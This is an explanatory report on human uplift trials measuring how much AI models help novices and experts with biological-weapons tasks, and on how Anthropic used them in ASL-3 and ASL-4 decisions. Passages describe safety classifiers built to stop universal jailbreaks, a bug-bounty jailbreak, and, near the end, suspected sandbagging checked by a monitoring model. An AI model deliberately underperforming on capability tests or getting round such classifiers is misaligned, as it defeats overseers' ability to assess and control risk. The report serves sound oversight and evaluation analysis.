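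On one task set, Long-Form Virology, the models did not help. Participants averaged 53.4% with the models and 58.2% without them, a difference small enough to be chance. The researchers had given everyone the main scientific paper behind the task, so nobody had to search for it. This suggests that much of a model's value to a novice may lie in finding the right source. The evidence for this is weak, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models sometimes refused to answer.

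Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. They conclude that the safeguards barely hindered misuse. But some questions may have looked like ordinary research and triggered no refusal, so a participant who reported no difficulty had not necessarily got past a safeguard.

### Laboratory pilots

In 2024, Anthropic ran a pilot in which eight people attempted basic laboratory procedures, some with a version of Claude and the others with only the internet. Anthropic saw no evidence of uplift. Everyone did surprisingly well, including the people without Claude, which left little room for a model to improve the results. Anthropic took this as a sign that tacit knowledge might be less of an obstacle than many had suggested. That inference applies only to simple procedures, and Anthropic described the experiment as very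 small.

A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States set a harder task, which was to get bacteria to produce proinsulin, the precursor of insulin, over three days. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, recruited ten employees with no laboratory experience and gave five of them, chosen at random, OpenAI's o1 model as well as the internet.

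On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 completed the task, compared with one of the five without it. If o1 made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur by chance about one time in four. By the end of a second attempt, four people with o1 had succeeded. The number without o1 who had succeeded by then is unclear, because Romero-Severson and colleagues report one additional success, which would make two, but give a total of three.

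An expert also helped participants who got stuck, which makes it harder to attribute success to the model or the internet. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that the task was too easy to distinguish the groups well. They think researchers should learn more from watching how people use a model than from testing for statistical significance in such small groups. In early runs with a version of ChatGPT that could process video and audio, for instance, the model often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. The o1 model seemed to avoid this problem, but participants said its long, detailed answers slowed them down.

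The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of more than 30 frontier systems. According to Transformer's news article *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. The Institute tested this capability in a laboratory. Feasibility is a stricter measure than a rubric score because the whole protocol has to work, but writing a protocol is a different skill from carrying it out.

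The Institute also found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with help from AI. Their success alone does not establish uplift, because novices with only the internet did better than researchers expected in both pilots.

### The eight-week randomized trial

A much larger laboratory trial took place between June and August 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The Frontier Model Forum and the non-profit Sentinel Bio helped fund the trial, so it appears to be the larger study that Anthropic said it was co-sponsoring.

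Participants in the model group could use Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and the leading models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including some released during the trial. The developers' safety classifiers, automated filters that block dangerous content, were off. All participants received four hours of training in using language models before they were randomly assigned to groups.

Over 39 four-hour sessions, participants attempted five tasks without instructions or help from staff. The three core tasks were to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus that cannot replicate on its own. Participants had to find protocols and choose the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

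Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial provides no evidence that models helped people complete the core tasks, but its results are compatible with anything from a large drop in the success rate to more than a doubling.

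Active Site, the research non-profit that ran the trial, gives these success rates for the separate tasks:

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| DNA assembly (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% |

The difference was clearest in cell culture. It narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants (p = 0.059) but reached it among those who attended nearly every session (p = 0.025). Participants with access to models also succeeded about six days sooner on average. Because Hong and colleagues tested several tasks, one result near the usual cut-off is only moderate evidence.

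The separate rates also allow a rough check of whether participants who succeeded at one step were more likely to succeed at another. Participants had to pass cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so completing the core sequence meant succeeding at both DNA assembly and virus production. If those successes were independent, about 2.9% of the model group and 2.2% of the internet group would have completed it. The actual rates were about two and three times as high, respectively. Success seems to have been concentrated in the same capable people, although nine completions are too few to measure this well.

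Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimate that language models would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of any improvement. They chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it is weaker evidence than a positive result on their preregistered measure would have been.

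Anthropic's thresholds of 2.8× and 5× concern a whole process, so the 1.42× should not be compared with them directly. If five tasks were all essential and independent, a gain of 1.42× at each would multiply to about 5.8× for all five. The estimate for the three core tasks together is a closer match, at 1.32×, and its interval of 0.69 to 2.35 lies entirely below 2.8×. The control group's low success rate left plenty of room for a larger multiple, which was not the case in Anthropic's written trials.

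The trial by Hong and colleagues covers only part of what a real attempt would require. They supplied the laboratory and materials, tested the tasks separately and simplified some of them, particularly DNA assembly. They caution against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

### Why the results differ

Novices gained a great deal from models in Anthropic's planning trial and in the computer-based study, but much less, if anything, in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues included the same Claude 4 models that Anthropic had tested, so older models do not explain the difference. Safeguards don't explain much of it either. They hindered some of RAND's teams and OpenAI's students, but the classifiers were off in the laboratory trial, and participants in Zhang and colleagues' study gained substantially with safeguards in place.

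Some of the apparent difference may be chance. Hong and colleagues designed the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would complete the core sequence. The internet group's actual rate was much lower, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The models may therefore have had an effect that the trial missed, although a very large one is unlikely. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted completion rates of 12% without models and 27% with them, overestimating both how well participants would do and how much the models would help.

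The results also depend on the scoring method. When Hong and colleagues divided the laboratory trial's last four tasks into 22 steps, the model group had a higher completion rate at 21 of them, even though slightly fewer people in that group finished the core sequence. The steps are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. Still, a score based on steps would have favoured the model group, while a count of completed projects did not. Similarly, in Anthropic's planning trial, people with Claude had much higher average scores, but every plan contained critical failures. If written trials counted only workable plans, their results might look more like those of the laboratory trial.

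Novices also struggled to use the models well. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, whereas experts write the questions in most benchmarks and use precise technical terms. In the computer-based study, models often did better without a novice, which supports this explanation. Using the models more does not seem to help. In the laboratory trial, people who exchanged more text with the models were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, nor were those who uploaded more images.

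The evidence on tacit knowledge is less clear. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes the evidence for uplift in laboratory tasks as mixed and lists limited tacit knowledge and experimental skill as significant barriers for non-experts. Participants' views fit that account, because both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. A video can show someone how to handle cells without contaminating them, which is hard to explain in text. As the weeks passed, participants with models also lost some confidence in the models' usefulness, while those without them increasingly believed that a model would have helped.

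However, the results for individual tasks suggest that tacit knowledge was not the main obstacle. Cell culture depends heavily on sterile technique and on judging cells by eye, yet more than half of the people with only the internet succeeded at it, and models seem to have helped most with it. Models gave no clear benefit in DNA assembly, which depends more on information, such as which fragments and reagents to choose. They often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but their requests were correct about as often as those of the internet group.

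Bad advice was therefore part of the obstacle in the laboratory, and better models could remove it without teaching anyone manual skills. Hong and colleagues note that specialised biology systems released since the trial make significantly fewer errors when analysing sequences and writing protocols.

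## How the evidence entered the ASL-3 decision

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the RSP, decide which safeguards a new model needs. Anthropic followed much the same procedure for all three models. Its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, wrote a report, and the Alignment Stress Testing team, a separate internal group, criticised it. The two officers read both documents before deciding. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors, oversaw the process.

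The planning trials were one part of the evidence. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic gave the decision-makers the highest scores any version of the model had reached, while the public card mostly gives scores for the released version. The decision-makers may therefore have seen evidence of a somewhat more capable model than the card describes.

### February 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet

The first results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were inconclusive. Anthropic found "complex patterns" in what the model could do, so the two internal teams did several extra rounds of analysis and criticism. The company then consulted outside experts on the final results. It called this its most rigorous evaluation process to date.

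Anthropic concluded that the model was far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold to stay under the ASL-2 standard. It listed the 2.1× uplift in the trials among the trends that deserved attention, but this was below its 2.8× limit. It also cited the critical failures in every plan as a reason to think the model's help was still limited.

Anthropic also warned that its recent tests suggested a "substantial probability" that the next model would need ASL-3 safeguards. In the meantime, it sped up work on classifiers and monitoring to strengthen the ASL-2 protections.

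A press account suggests that the decision was harder than the card implies. According to the news site Hvylya, which summarises a TIME (2026) investigation of Anthropic, five members of the red team received results from a controlled trial indicating that the upcoming model could help terrorists make biological weapons. They studied the data for hours but could not be sure that the model was safe. Anthropic reportedly delayed the release by ten days.

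This account is second-hand. In the card, Anthropic describes extra rounds of review, which are consistent with the account, but does not mention a delay. Hvylya does not identify the trial. The planning trials are the most likely candidate because they are the only controlled trials with people that Anthropic reports for this model.

If the account is accurate, the trials affected the February release, although they did not change the safeguards. Under the RSP, Anthropic could not keep a model under ASL-2 while it was unsure whether the model was far enough below the threshold. So either something in those ten days must have resolved the team's doubt, or the doubt must have been about a broader question of safety. Anthropic has published the reasons for its conclusion but not how its internal assessment changed.

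### Protections chosen in advance

After the February launch, Anthropic decided to put ASL-3 protections on its next, most advanced model even if it had not yet determined that the model needed them. Anthropic said it wanted the protections ready before the RSP might require them, and that it expected to need practice because a first version would have faults that would show up only in use.

The February evidence contributed to this choice. Anthropic explains that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had improved somewhat on proxy tasks for making biological weapons, and that the pace of progress suggested later models would soon be near or past the threshold. The planning trials were among those proxy tasks.

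The influence of the second round of trials is harder to establish because Anthropic has not given the date of its decision. In its detailed report, Anthropic places the decision after the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in its shorter announcement, "in the lead up to releasing Claude Opus 4". Both descriptions cover the same three months, so the Opus 4 trial scores may have arrived before or after the decision.

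Anthropic's testing plan suggests that the company already expected to use ASL-3 for Opus 4, the larger model. In the Claude 4 system card, Anthropic says it concentrated on ruling out ASL-4 for both Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and ASL-3 for Sonnet 4. It does not list ruling out ASL-3 for Opus 4 as a priority.

### May 2025: two models, two standards

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 and Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. As reasons for the Opus 4 decision, Anthropic cited stronger results on virus acquisition tasks, more worrying answers in expert red-teaming, and better tool use in long tasks. It also said that several outside red-teaming partners had found the model qualitatively different from any they had tested before.

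Anthropic had several signs that Opus 4 was more capable, but they were not fully independent. Better tool use would raise the scores on the virus acquisition tasks, and Deloitte worked on both those tasks and the red-teaming.

The planning trial is missing from that list and from the card's summary of the biological results for Opus 4. Anthropic draws its conclusion from the trial only in the passage that reports the scores, where it calls the 2.53× result "sufficiently close" to the limit that the company could not rule out ASL-3. Anthropic does cite the trial in the summary for Sonnet 4, as evidence that novices gained less from the smaller model.

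The rest of the case for Sonnet 4 was that it had not improved enough on Claude 3.7 Sonnet to require ASL-3. Deloitte's red-teamers found the two similar, and Sonnet 4 did only slightly better on the virology tasks. Comparing a new model with one already judged acceptable is reasonable, but if Anthropic had been wrong about Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, the similarity would not show that Sonnet 4 was acceptable.

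Anthropic also described Sonnet 4's improvements in two ways, saying in the card that they "remained below" the ASL-3 thresholds of concern and in the report on the new safeguards that they "did not approach" those thresholds. The first wording fits the published results better, because both of the model's virology scores were in the middle zone, where Anthropic's rule calls for more evidence.

Before it could release Opus 4 under ASL-3, Anthropic had to establish that ASL-3 was enough. Anthropic reports that Opus 4 did about as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet on creative biology questions and short computational tasks, and could not complete them consistently. Red-teamers also thought the model was unlikely to give experts substantial help in developing new threats. Anthropic was confident in ruling out the need for ASL-4.

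### Three different claims about Opus 4

Anthropic made two claims about Opus 4, both weaker than a finding that the model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and each relates differently to the trial. Readers of news about the release could easily think the company had made that stronger finding.

| Claim | Anthropic's position in May 2025 | What the trial contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 had crossed the CBRN-3 threshold | Not determined | Better plans, but none without critical failures |
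| Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed it | Yes | A multiple just under the 2.8× limit |
| Anthropic chose ASL-3 protections in advance | Yes | Scores from the February round, and perhaps from the May round |

The trial alone could not have established the first claim. Novices wrote much better plans with Opus 4, but nobody knows how much better a written plan has to be to count as significant help.

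The second claim alone was enough to make ASL-3 compulsory, and the evidence for it is fairly strong. With a group of eight to ten people, Anthropic could not show that the true uplift was below 2.8×, and the red-teaming and virology results gave further reason for doubt. Someone who thinks Opus 4 was probably harmless in a novice's hands could still accept this claim, because it is about what Anthropic could rule out.

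The third claim is about Anthropic's planning. A company can add stronger safeguards to a model for practice, whatever the tests show, and Anthropic notes that the RSP allows it to apply a higher standard even when it isn't sure the model needs one. Anthropic combines this explanation with the second claim, stressing in the announcement that it decided proactively and writing in the card that its inability to rule out ASL-3 capabilities "led to" the precautionary decision.

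Both explanations can be true. Anthropic may have planned the protections in the spring and then found that the test results required them. The order affects how much of the decision can be attributed to the trial, because if the plan came first, the May scores confirmed a choice Anthropic had already made.

Anthropic called the release under ASL-3 a "precautionary, provisional action". It was still evaluating whether Opus 4 needed the stricter standard and wrote that it might return the model to ASL-2 if it did not. But Anthropic had no pressing reason under the RSP to finish the evaluation, since the stricter safeguards were already in place.

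A later statement by Anthropic does not settle the question either. WHDH's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* quotes the company as writing in September 2026 that older models, including Opus 4, had been "well below the threshold" for meaningfully assisting a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. The CBRN-3 threshold is instead about novices, and Anthropic said in the same passage that the safeguards on those models were mostly meant to keep novices from recreating known weapons.

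### Would a different multiple have changed the outcome?

Anthropic would almost certainly have released Opus 4 under ASL-3 even if the Opus 4 group had averaged 42%, as the Sonnet 4 group did, for an uplift of 1.70×. One virology score would still have been above Anthropic's rule-in threshold, red-teamers would still have seen substantially increased risk in parts of the pathway, and Anthropic had decided to protect its next most advanced model regardless. The lower uplift would mainly have strengthened Anthropic's case for removing the protections later.

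A higher multiple would have made little difference to the safeguards either. Anthropic had said in February that an average of 80% would indicate ASL-3 capabilities. If the group had reached that level, Anthropic would have been required to apply the ASL-3 standard, which it applied anyway. The next level up depends on how much a model helps state programmes, which a trial with novices does not measure.

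The trial could have mattered a great deal for Sonnet 4, whose virology scores were too high to rule out ASL-3. The case for ASL-2 therefore needed other evidence. Expert red-teaming provided some, and the trial provided the only direct comparison of novices with and without the model. If the trial had found 2.5× uplift, Anthropic would have had to explain why a result too close to the limit for Opus 4 was acceptable for Sonnet 4.

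The trial therefore seems to have most influenced the decision about Sonnet 4, where its evidence was weakest because the result was provisional and came from an early snapshot. Given the red-teamers' view, Anthropic may well have been right to expect that further testing would not change the decision, but it has not said how high the finished Sonnet 4's uplift multiple would have had to be to change it.

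Anthropic also has not said how close to the 2.8× threshold is too close. Opus 4's 2.53× was about 10% below it, and Sonnet 4's multiple was 39% below. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's original 2.1× was 25% below, and in February Anthropic noted only that this was under the threshold. If Anthropic applied the same standard both times, the cut-off was somewhere between 2.1× and 2.53×, though the change of rubric makes even that uncertain.

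Anthropic still had good reason to treat 2.53× as too close to the threshold, because the RSP calls for a safety margin and a narrow pass in a small trial does not provide one.

### What the ASL-3 Standard added

The main new deployment measure was a set of classifiers, separate language models that check users' inputs and Claude's outputs in real time and block a narrow range of harmful content. Anthropic trained them on synthetic examples of prohibited and permitted requests and at first aimed them only at biological weapons. Their main purpose is to stop universal jailbreaks, prompting strategies that defeat a model's safeguards reliably enough to extract a long series of answers. Anthropic also added slower monitoring after the fact, rewards for researchers who report jailbreaks, and a procedure for retraining the classifiers when someone finds a new one. Vetted organisations with legitimate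 needs could apply for exemptions. To protect the model weights, Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls. For example, employees who want access to the weights must give a reason and get a second person's approval, and limits on outgoing data make it harder to copy such large files unnoticed.

The classifiers make it harder for users of the public product to get the help that the trial participants had, and the security controls make it harder to get that help by stealing the model.

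Anthropic reports one limited test of how much the ASL-3 safeguards help. On tens of thousands of simple harmful requests covering many subjects, Opus 4 responded harmlessly 98.43% of the time without the safeguards and 98.76% with them, which is about a fifth fewer harmful responses. The safeguards blocked every harmful answer when Anthropic repeated the biology requests. But single blunt requests are the easy case, and the test does not show how well the classifiers would handle a patient attacker who spreads a project over many innocent-looking questions.

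Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the measures were meant to target the most destructive weapons, those that could cause a pandemic, rather than every possible misuse. Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, published on the day of the release, also reports that a researcher had by then found one universal jailbreak through the reward programme. Anthropic fixed it and paid the researcher $25,000.

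### Criticisms of the decision

One objection is that the RSP does not contain the 2.8× and 5× thresholds. Anthropic can therefore change them from one model to the next without amending the policy, and outsiders cannot hold it to thresholds it never committed to.

A numerical limit written into the policy in February would have meant something different by May, because Deloitte changed its rubric between the rounds. A binding limit of 2.8× would also have let Anthropic release Opus 4 under ASL-2. The RSP's general rule, which puts the burden of proof on the company, led to a more cautious decision.

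But that reply depends on who applies the rule. Anthropic used its discretion to treat 2.53× as too high, and it could use the same discretion to treat 2.9× as tolerable by pointing to the critical failures or the limits of written trials. If Anthropic published, before each trial, which results would lead to which standard, it could reduce this problem and still keep its flexibility.

The second main objection is that Anthropic judges its own models. Perrigo points out that the RSP is voluntary, no regulator checks whether Anthropic complies, and breaking it carries no outside penalty beyond damage to the company's reputation. Anthropic was earning more than $2 billion a year from Claude at the time, and Claude competed directly with ChatGPT, so delaying a model would have been expensive.

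The Alignment Stress Testing team independently criticises the red team's report, and external experts saw the final results. But the stress-testing team is part of Anthropic, and two Anthropic officers make the final decision. In the published record, no outside body says it agreed with the standards chosen for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.

Anthropic also argues, according to Perrigo, that the RSP gives it a commercial reason to build safeguards in time, since it would lose customers if it had to hold back a model. The events of early 2025 fit this argument. Anthropic anticipated the stricter standard, prepared for it, and released Opus 4 without having to choose between its policy and its schedule.

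This success also makes the May decision limited evidence of Anthropic's willingness to follow the policy when doing so requires a large sacrifice. The safeguards were ready by May, so Anthropic gave up relatively little by admitting that it could not rule out the danger. February was a harder test, and Anthropic found then that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not need ASL-3. It had made significant progress towards ASL-3 but had not finished, so a finding that the model might need it would probably have meant a much longer delay.

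There is no evidence that commercial pressure affected that finding. The extra rounds of review and the reported ten-day delay suggest that staff took the question seriously, and the later revision of the multiple to 1.53× made the decision look safer than it had at the time. But outsiders cannot check the reasoning, and a company most needs an independent judge when caution is expensive.

Critics can also argue that Anthropic weakened its commitments before it had to meet them. It revised the RSP on 14 May 2025, eight days before the release. The revised policy, which Anthropic quotes in its report on the safeguards, excludes "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" from the scope of ASL-3 security. It defines sophisticated insiders as those who have continuing access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. The October 2024 version had excluded only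 highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. The new standard therefore no longer covers an employee with access to the weights who acts alone or for a criminal group.

This change did not affect the decision about whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3, but it made ASL-3 easier to satisfy.

Anthropic can reply that it still checks such employees, since they too need a second person's approval to access the weights. It also said that it would keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders. Few organisations can fully protect a secret from the people who work with it every day, so the narrower promise may be more honest. But Anthropic made that promise a week before the release, which invites the suspicion that it adjusted the standard to fit what it had managed to build.

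Some of Anthropic's public statements were more alarming than the system card. Kaplan told TIME that someone could try to make a virus capable of causing a pandemic, and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible." He also said that Opus 4 had performed significantly better in the uplift trials than Google search or earlier models. Perrigo's article does not mention the critical failures that the card reported in every plan.

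In the same interview, Kaplan was as cautious as the card. He said Anthropic was not claiming to know "for sure this model is risky", only that the model was close enough that the company could not rule out the danger. The two statements are literally consistent, since something that might be possible has not been ruled out, but they would give a reader quite different ideas of how likely the danger is.

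Kaplan's reference to modelling is harder to assess. He probably meant Anthropic's unpublished probabilistic model, and the card includes no estimate from it. If Anthropic did find, using that model, that a novice with Opus 4 might succeed, that finding is stronger evidence than any of the trial scores. It would also help to explain why Anthropic treated an uplift multiple below its own limit as a warning.

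## How Anthropic tested later models

Anthropic appears never to have decided whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed the CBRN-3 threshold. It kept the ASL-3 protections on that model and applied them to later Opus models. Its human trials shifted to testing whether Claude could help experts. The system cards for Opus 4.1, 4.5, 4.6 and 5 report no new acquisition-planning trial with novices.

### The unfinished determination

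Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), published in August for Claude Opus 4.1, still calls ASL-3 "a precautionary measure" for both Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. The RSP required comprehensive tests only when a model was notably more capable than the last one Anthropic had fully tested, or when six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Opus 4.1 met neither condition, but Anthropic still ran some automated tests, without human trials or expert red-teaming. On the two long-form virology tasks, Opus 4.1 scored 0.86 and 0.67, compared with 0.84 and 0.72 for Opus 4. These differences were small and in opposite directions, so they gave no new reason to place Opus 4 on either side of the threshold.

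In November 2025, Anthropic wrote that it had applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4.5 because of the model's "demonstrated capabilities", and no longer called the step a precaution. It said ASL-3 safeguards were appropriate given better results on the virology tasks and on parts of a DNA screening test. It did not say that Opus 4.5 had crossed CBRN-3, though the new wording could suggest that.

In the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic described its handling of Opus 4 as an example of "a cautious approach" under uncertainty. Nine months after releasing Opus 4, it still did not claim that the model had crossed the threshold. By July 2026 Anthropic was using a very similar threshold for novices, and it wrote in the card for Claude Opus 5, a much more capable model, that it was "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes it. If Anthropic cannot settle the question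 for Opus 5, it has probably not settled it for Opus 4, though this is an inference.

Anthropic does not explain why it stopped running the acquisition trial. The most likely reason is that its Opus models already had ASL-3 protections, so the result could no longer change the safeguards. Anthropic makes a similar general argument in the Opus 5 card, saying that whether a model has crossed a threshold matters less when the necessary protections are already in place. It also says it may skip uplift trials for models that are not its most capable.

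### Experts writing a virology protocol

The human trial in the Opus 4.5 card concerned CBRN-4, the threshold for substantial help to state programmes. The participants had PhD-level expertise, presumably because a state programme would already employ scientists. They had four days to work out a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a virus that Anthropic describes only as challenging. One group used a helpful-only version of Opus 4.5, and the control group had only the internet. Deloitte designed the trial and a rubric with 18 possible critical failures. Anthropic's description does not include the number of participants.

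Anthropic pre-registered two results that would be an important signal of growing capability: an uplift of more than 2×, and an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures in the group with Claude. The table gives the results for Opus 4.5 and the other models Anthropic tested on this task.

| Model | Time allowed | Average score with Claude | Uplift | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
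| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Not stated | 40.3% | 1.32× | 9.57 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Two days | 49.8% | 1.82× | 8.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Four days | 66.8% | 1.97× | 5.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Three days | 52% | Not stated | 6.6 |

Anthropic compared each group with a control group that had the same amount of time. Dividing each score by its uplift multiple gives control averages of about 27% in the Opus 4 trial and 34% in the Opus 4.5 trial. If Anthropic had divided the Opus 4.5 score by the Opus 4 control average, the uplift would have been about 2.4×, but that figure would have included the effect of two extra days.

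The 1.97× result was less than 2% below the 2× limit. The control group averaged 34%, so one more percentage point in the Opus 4.5 group would have reached the limit. In May 2025, Anthropic had treated a result 10% below its limit as too close to rule out ASL-3. This time it concluded that Opus 4.5 had not crossed CBRN-4, though it admitted that the case was less clear than it would like.

Anthropic had other grounds for that conclusion. Participants with Claude averaged 5.8 critical failures, well above the 4.5 that would have caused concern. Anthropic also called both limits highly conservative and said a written protocol may be a poor guide to what happens in a laboratory. But it had called its limits for the acquisition trials conservative too. Anthropic was stricter with Opus 4 than with Opus 4.5 if judged by the uplift multiple alone.

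Anthropic also acknowledged that it had a limited understanding of state programmes and of how test results translate into risk from them, partly because the relevant information is restricted. A novice's needs are easier to imagine than those of a secret government laboratory, so the CBRN-4 limits had a weaker basis than the CBRN-3 limits.

### A new limit for critical failures

Anthropic repeated the virology trial for Opus 4.6, over three days instead of four. The result would now count as a sign of concern only if critical failures averaged below 1.8 out of 18, instead of 4.5. Anthropic attributed the change to further analysis and expert advice, and said the new figure better represented the difficulty of turning a complex protocol into physical work. The Opus 4.6 card does not mention the 2× limit for this trial or give an uplift multiple.

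Suppose a protocol can fail at 18 points, independently and with equal probability. At the old limit, an average of 4.5 failures, the chance that a protocol has none is 0.75¹⁸, or about 0.6%. At the new limit, an average of 1.8, the chance is 0.9¹⁸, or about 15%. Anthropic would therefore have taken notice under the old limit when hardly any expert could write a workable protocol, but under the new one only when about one in seven could.

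The new limit is closer to the point of real danger, so it is less useful as an early warning. Anthropic had said in November that it might revise the old one. The revision did not change the outcome for Opus 4.6, because its users averaged 6.6 critical failures, which is above both limits.

The results for Opus 4.5 also changed. Its own card gives an average score of 66.8% and 5.8 critical failures, while the Opus 4.6 card gives 61% and 5.6. The figures for Opus 4 are the same in both cards apart from rounding. Anthropic does not explain the difference. It had asked more virology experts for feedback on the trial, so graders may have marked some protocols again, but that is a guess. If the control average stayed at 34%, the new score would reduce the uplift from 1.97× to about 1.8×, a change several times larger than the gap between 1.97× and the 2× limit.

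According to Anthropic, Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful to the experts than Opus 4.5. The shorter time limit may explain part of the difference, and it is hard to tell whether the difference is more than chance without knowing the number of participants.

### The creative biology trial

Anthropic ran a second trial for Opus 4.6 to test whether a model could raise good researchers to the level of world-class experts. Twenty people with PhDs in molecular biology took part. Some had Claude through its ordinary website, with web search and extended thinking, and the others had only the internet. They spent up to 20 hours over three days writing detailed reports on novel biological workflows. Several experts, including former government staff, graded the reports independently.

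The pre-registered criterion required the participants with Claude to do significantly better than the control group, and at least some of them to succeed fully. They scored about twice as high as the control group, but the graders did not broadly agree that any single plan was highly creative or likely to succeed. Anthropic concluded that Claude could speed up research and brainstorming but did not provide the creative leap that novel biological threats would require.

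This criterion avoids a weakness of the acquisition trials, because a high ratio of scores is not enough if nobody completes the task. But so few people took part that the absence of success is weak evidence. If ten people had Claude and none succeeded, the true success rate could still be as high as about 26% at the 95% confidence level. The groups may have been even smaller, because Anthropic also compares people using Opus 4.5 with people using Opus 4.6 and doesn't say whether the twenty participants include both.

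### What changed from the 2025 design

| | Acquisition planning, 2025 | Virology protocol | Creative biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Novices | People with PhD-level expertise | 20 molecular biology PhDs |
| Control group | Internet only | Internet only | Internet only |
| Task | A whole plan for obtaining a weapon | One written protocol | A report on novel workflows |
| Measure | Ratio of average scores | Ratio of scores and critical failures for Opus 4.5, critical failures for Opus 4.6 | Difference in scores, and whether anyone fully succeeded |
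| Result that would cause concern | 5× or more, with 2.8× or less acceptable | Above 2× or fewer than 4.5 failures, later fewer than 1.8 | A significant difference and some full successes |
| Main result | 2.53× with Opus 4 | 1.97× and 5.8 failures with Opus 4.5, 6.6 failures with Opus 4.6 | About 2×, with no plan broadly judged likely to succeed |

Anthropic says it chose the virology task because the task represents the highly specialised knowledge needed to work with catastrophic agents. It says it set the newer failure limit because critical failures reflect the obstacles people would meet in practice. Anthropic does not compare these trials with the acquisition trials or say that one replaced the other.

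A single protocol is easier to grade than a whole plan because specialists can agree in advance on where it might fail. But it leaves out the overall planning that made the acquisition trials relevant to novices, and an expert who writes a good protocol with Claude's help already knows much that a novice does not.

Counting critical failures avoids the problems with expressing uplift as a multiple of a small control average, but the count alone does not measure uplift. If experts with only the internet averaged 1.7 critical failures, a group with Claude could also average 1.7 and trigger the new limit, even though the model had added nothing. Anthropic still needs the control group to tell whether Claude helped.

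Two models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4, appear in both the novice trials and the expert virology trials. For novices, the uplift was 1.53× with Claude 3.7 Sonnet (under the updated rubric) and 2.53× with Opus 4. For experts, it was 1.32× and 1.82×. Experts may need less help, but the tasks and rubrics differ too much to establish this. Opus 4 gave the larger uplift in both sets of trials, which modestly supports the view that it was the more useful model.

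### Objections to the Opus 4.6 evaluation

By February 2026, Opus 4.6 scored so well on most of the automated tests for ASL-4 that Anthropic could no longer use them to rule out the capability. It therefore relied more on the human uplift trials than it had for Opus 4. Its other main evidence was red-teaming by more than a dozen experts, who found the model useful for summarising literature and generating ideas but poor at telling good ideas from implausible ones.

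In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that ASL-3 was right for this model but argued that Anthropic's process was breaking down. He objected, among other things, that some people would call doubled performance in the creative biology trial "substantial uplift", which is close to the wording of the CBRN-4 threshold. He was not very reassured that none of the plans would have worked from start to finish.

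Anthropic can fairly defend the trial by saying that it set its criterion in advance and the participants did not meet it. This is a less convincing defence of the threshold itself, because Anthropic had not explained how much help to a state programme would count as substantial. Setting the threshold in advance prevents Anthropic from moving it after seeing the results, but without a clear account of the threat, it cannot show that the threshold was in the right place. Mowshowitz considered it unacceptable, and close to a violation of the RSP, that the company still described its ASL-4 threat model as preliminary.

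He also found it suspicious that results had improved on harmless tasks but barely on dangerous ones. Opus 4.6 scored 60% on a set of creative biology questions, up from 52% for Opus 4.5, yet participants in the creative biology trial did no better with the newer model. One possible explanation is sandbagging, when a model deliberately performs below its ability. Anthropic had another Claude model check 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests, and staff reviewed the suspicious ones. They found no explicit sandbagging, but Anthropic acknowledged that such a check could miss subtle cases.

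More ordinary explanations seem likelier than sandbagging, although Anthropic's published results cannot rule it out. The virology participants had one day less than the previous group, and small trials can easily miss a modest improvement. Zhang and colleagues also found that people often do worse than the model they are using, so a better model might not produce better reports within three days.

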